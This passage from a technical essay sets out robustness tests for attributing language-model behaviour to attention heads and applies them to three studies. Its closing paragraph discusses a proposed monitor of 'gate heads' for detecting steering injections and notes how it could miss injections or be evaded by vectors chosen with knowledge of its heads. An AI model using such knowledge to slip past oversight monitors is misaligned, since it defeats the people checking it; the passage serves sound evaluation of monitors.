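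A faithfulness score depends on what replaces the ablated components. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation could considerably alter the scores of published circuits, and concluded that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

One reason is that faithfulness measures the scores of the circuit and the full model relative to the score of the fully ablated model. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has a logit difference of 2. If we replace all activations with their averages, the ablated model might score 0, which gives a faithfulness of 2/4, or 0.5. If we instead use activations from a prompt that favours the other name, it might score −4, which gives (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75. This example keeps the circuit's output fixed,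 but in practice it changes too, because the circuit receives different inputs from the ablated components.

The replacement also changes which task the circuit has to perform. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the corrupted prompt has a random name in place of one of the two original names, so the circuit only has to prefer the correct name to a random one.

Another choice is how much of each selected component to keep. Makou and colleagues compared circuits that keep only the selected edges with more lenient circuits that keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The lenient version raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Head gates are lenient in the same way, because they act on all of a head's outgoing edges.

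An attribution to heads should pass under at least zero, mean and resample ablation. A fair standard for passing is that the selected heads beat their matched random sets under all three, even if the scores differ across ablations. If the selection passes under only one, the claim should name that ablation.

### Tests that need more training

**Repeated seeds.** Accuracy can be stable across seeds even when the selected heads are not. SITE's accuracy on the 57 short tasks had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points over three seeds, but Park and colleagues don't report how often each head was selected. An attribution needs that count, because in causal head gating few heads kept their role in every fit. Ten fits give only a rough estimate of a head's selection rate. At 95% confidence, a head selected in all ten has a true rate above 74%, while the rate for a head selected in none could still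 be as high as 26%.

**Varying the data.** An attribution can also vary with the training examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) draws many random subsamples of the data, runs a discovery method on each and decides by vote which components belong to the circuit. If a vote is too close, the component stays out. Small changes to the dataset provably can't reverse the remaining decisions.

A simple version of the argument works as follows. Suppose each subsample includes every example independently with probability $p$, and somebody adds or deletes $r$ examples in the full dataset. A subsample contains none of those examples with probability $(1-p)^r$, and in that case the change makes no difference to it. A component's share of the votes can therefore change by at most

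$$1-(1-p)^r.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $r = 4$, that is 18.5 points, so a component with more than 68.5% of the votes would keep its majority after any four additions or deletions. The true share is unknown, so the lower end of its confidence interval has to exceed 68.5%.

In image classification experiments, the certified circuits were smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones, including on unfamiliar kinds of images. But the guarantee covers only stability. If every subsample led the optimiser to the same pair of cancelling heads, the vote would be unanimous, but the result would still be behaviour that the full model lacks.

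**Selections from other tasks.** Using heads selected for a different task keeps the benefit of training but changes its aim, so it is a stricter comparison than random heads. A task's own selection should clearly beat those from unrelated tasks and do about as well as those from near-identical ones. Park and colleagues ran this test on several models. For finding the alphabetically first of five words, these were the accuracies in per cent:

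| Model | Heads selected for the same task | Heads selected for three words | Heads selected for the alphabetically last of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8 | 42.4 | 5.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 88.6 | 26.7 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.6 | 96.7 | 1.0 |

Only the largest model passes on both counts. The reverse transfer is even odder in Mixtral, where heads selected for three-word problems reached 47.1% on those problems, while heads selected for five-word problems reached 76.7% on them. The three-word training evidently missed a much better selection, so the heads it chose can't be a reliable guide to what three-word problems need.

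For masks over weights or neurons, the control is to repeat the search on a model with random weights. For head masks, the control is to keep the trained model and fit a mask to a nonsense task. If the control works as well as the original search, the original success is not evidence that the model already contained the mechanism.

### Agreement with independent evidence

An attribution should be checked against a second method that has a different objective. Activation patching is a natural choice, but the comparison must account for overlap by chance. SITE selects about half of all heads, so it would share about five heads with a list of ten from patching even if the two selections were unrelated.

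Attribution patching is a check that takes less compute, provided the researcher first confirms that its estimates are sound. Zhang and Wang prove an error bound based on a reliability score $\tilde R$, the size of the second-order term relative to the estimate. The error, as a fraction of the estimate, lies between $(1-\alpha)\tilde R$ and $(1+\alpha)\tilde R$, where $\alpha$ is small if the curvature hardly changes over the patch. With an estimate of 2, $\tilde R = 0.75$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the error is between 1.2 and 1.8, which is too large for the estimate to support or contradict an attribution.

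The value of $\alpha$ depends on a smoothness constant that can only be estimated. With the estimated constants, the underlying bound held for 82% of the component–prompt pairs examined in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma 2 2B. The practical rule is to run exact patching on any head whose reliability score is close to 1 and on any head whose estimate is near zero, where the ratio means little.

The test that takes the most work is recovering a circuit that is already known, which usually requires building or training a model for the purpose. It shows whether the method can find the right answer at all, and it can also show whether a negative result is informative. Makou and colleagues' check with two known rules served this purpose because ablations had first confirmed that six of the small transformers used different components for the two rules. They also calculated that their transfer test would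 reliably detect an accuracy advantage only if it was at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software, rather than sampling, to find circuits that provably agree with the full model for every input in a continuous region, or for every replacement activation within a given range. The experiments used vision models. A region around an image contains many similar images, but a region around a sentence's token vectors usually contains no other sentence, so the same guarantee would be less informative for a language model. Verification also becomes much harder as networks grow.

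### Applying the tests to three studies

The table applies these tests to SITE, causal head gating and the 32-head sets in the introspection study. The entries for causal head gating are based on the main text of the paper by Nam and colleagues.

| Test | SITE | Causal head gating | Introspection study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Passed | Passed, for contrastive masks | Passed |
| Same heads, new format | Not reported | Not reported | Passed, with varying strength |
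| Complement | Passed | Passed, for up to 50 heads | Not reported |
| Matched random sets | Not reported | Not reported | Passed, on validation data |
| Opposite intervention | Not reported | Not reported | Passed in Qwen and Gemma, weak in Llama |
| Whole-state reference | Failed: 90.0%, against 76.8% for a ten-example prompt | Not reported | Passed |
| Several ablation types | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
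| Repeated seeds, head by head | Not reported | Failed for most heads | Not reported |
| Selections from other tasks | Passed for most tasks shown | Not reported | Not reported |
| Random-weight model | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Independent method | Not reported | Passed, using each head's best score over 10 to 20 fits | Not reported |
| Known circuit | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

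Some entries needed judgement. SITE beats the ten-example prompt, which is what an adaptation method should do, so it fails the whole-state test only as an account of what examples do inside the model. The introspection study passes because, averaged over the label settings, copying the 32 heads never produced a larger change than the difference between the clean and injected runs.

Zou and colleagues didn't repeat the search with different seeds, but as a related check they reran it in Gemma over a wider range of layers. Random selection would have put 18 of the 32 heads in the earlier layers, but the two searches put only five and two there. The concentration in later layers therefore doesn't simply reflect the original choice of layers to search.

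Several gaps would take little compute to fill. At the speed Park and colleagues report, running SITE's test of 19 random sets on 200 prompts would take about an hour on one GPU.

### How much evidence does each use need?

A good attribution does not necessarily show where to change a model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with noise, to find the layers that seemed to store a fact, and then edited the weights of one layer at a time to replace the fact. The tracing results gave essentially no indication of which layer would be best to edit, and edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little. In one variant of the task, the tracing results did relate to editing success, but the choice of layer alone predicted it far better.

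An edit can succeed by overriding a fact after the model has retrieved it, or by changing an input that the retrieval depends on. So the result doesn't show that causal tracing is wrong about the unedited model, and a successful edit at one place doesn't show that the fact is stored there. Wang and Veitch make the second point in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), where optimised edits at randomly chosen places could change behaviour as effectively as training the full model.

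Later work is divided on whether localisation can help. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues distinguish components that matter for the output from components that carry out an identifiable step, in this case looking up facts about a subject. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the question changed format, and the model was less likely to relearn the old fact. This is compatible with the results of Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured whether an edit succeeded, because many locations may allow a successful edit but fewer a durable one. However, *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025) found that effective unlearning did not require changing any particular set of parameters.

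A weak attribution may be enough for choosing where to adapt a model. Adapting the selected heads should work better on held-out data than adapting the same number of random heads, by enough to justify the effort of finding them. In LoFiT, random heads already gave nearly 90% of the improvement. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether another set would work equally well or whether the method creates something new.

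A claim about how the model works needs a test of the opposite intervention, a count of the seeds in which the result holds, several ablations, and agreement with an independent method. It should also predict behavior that was not used to find it, as the bracket-counting circuit in OpenAI's sparse models predicted errors on long lists.

Safety decisions need evidence about the cases that matter most, which are often rare or deliberately hard to detect. Zou and colleagues suggest that monitoring their gate heads could show whether a model has registered an attempt to steer it. The injection's effect on these heads' attention to the affected place was 1.8 to 5.3 times as large for concepts that the models located well as for concepts they usually missed. A monitor based on that response would probably be least sensitive to the injections that the model itself fails to report. Anyone planning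 to rely on it would first need to measure its rates of missed injections and false alarms, including for vectors chosen by someone who knows which heads it uses.
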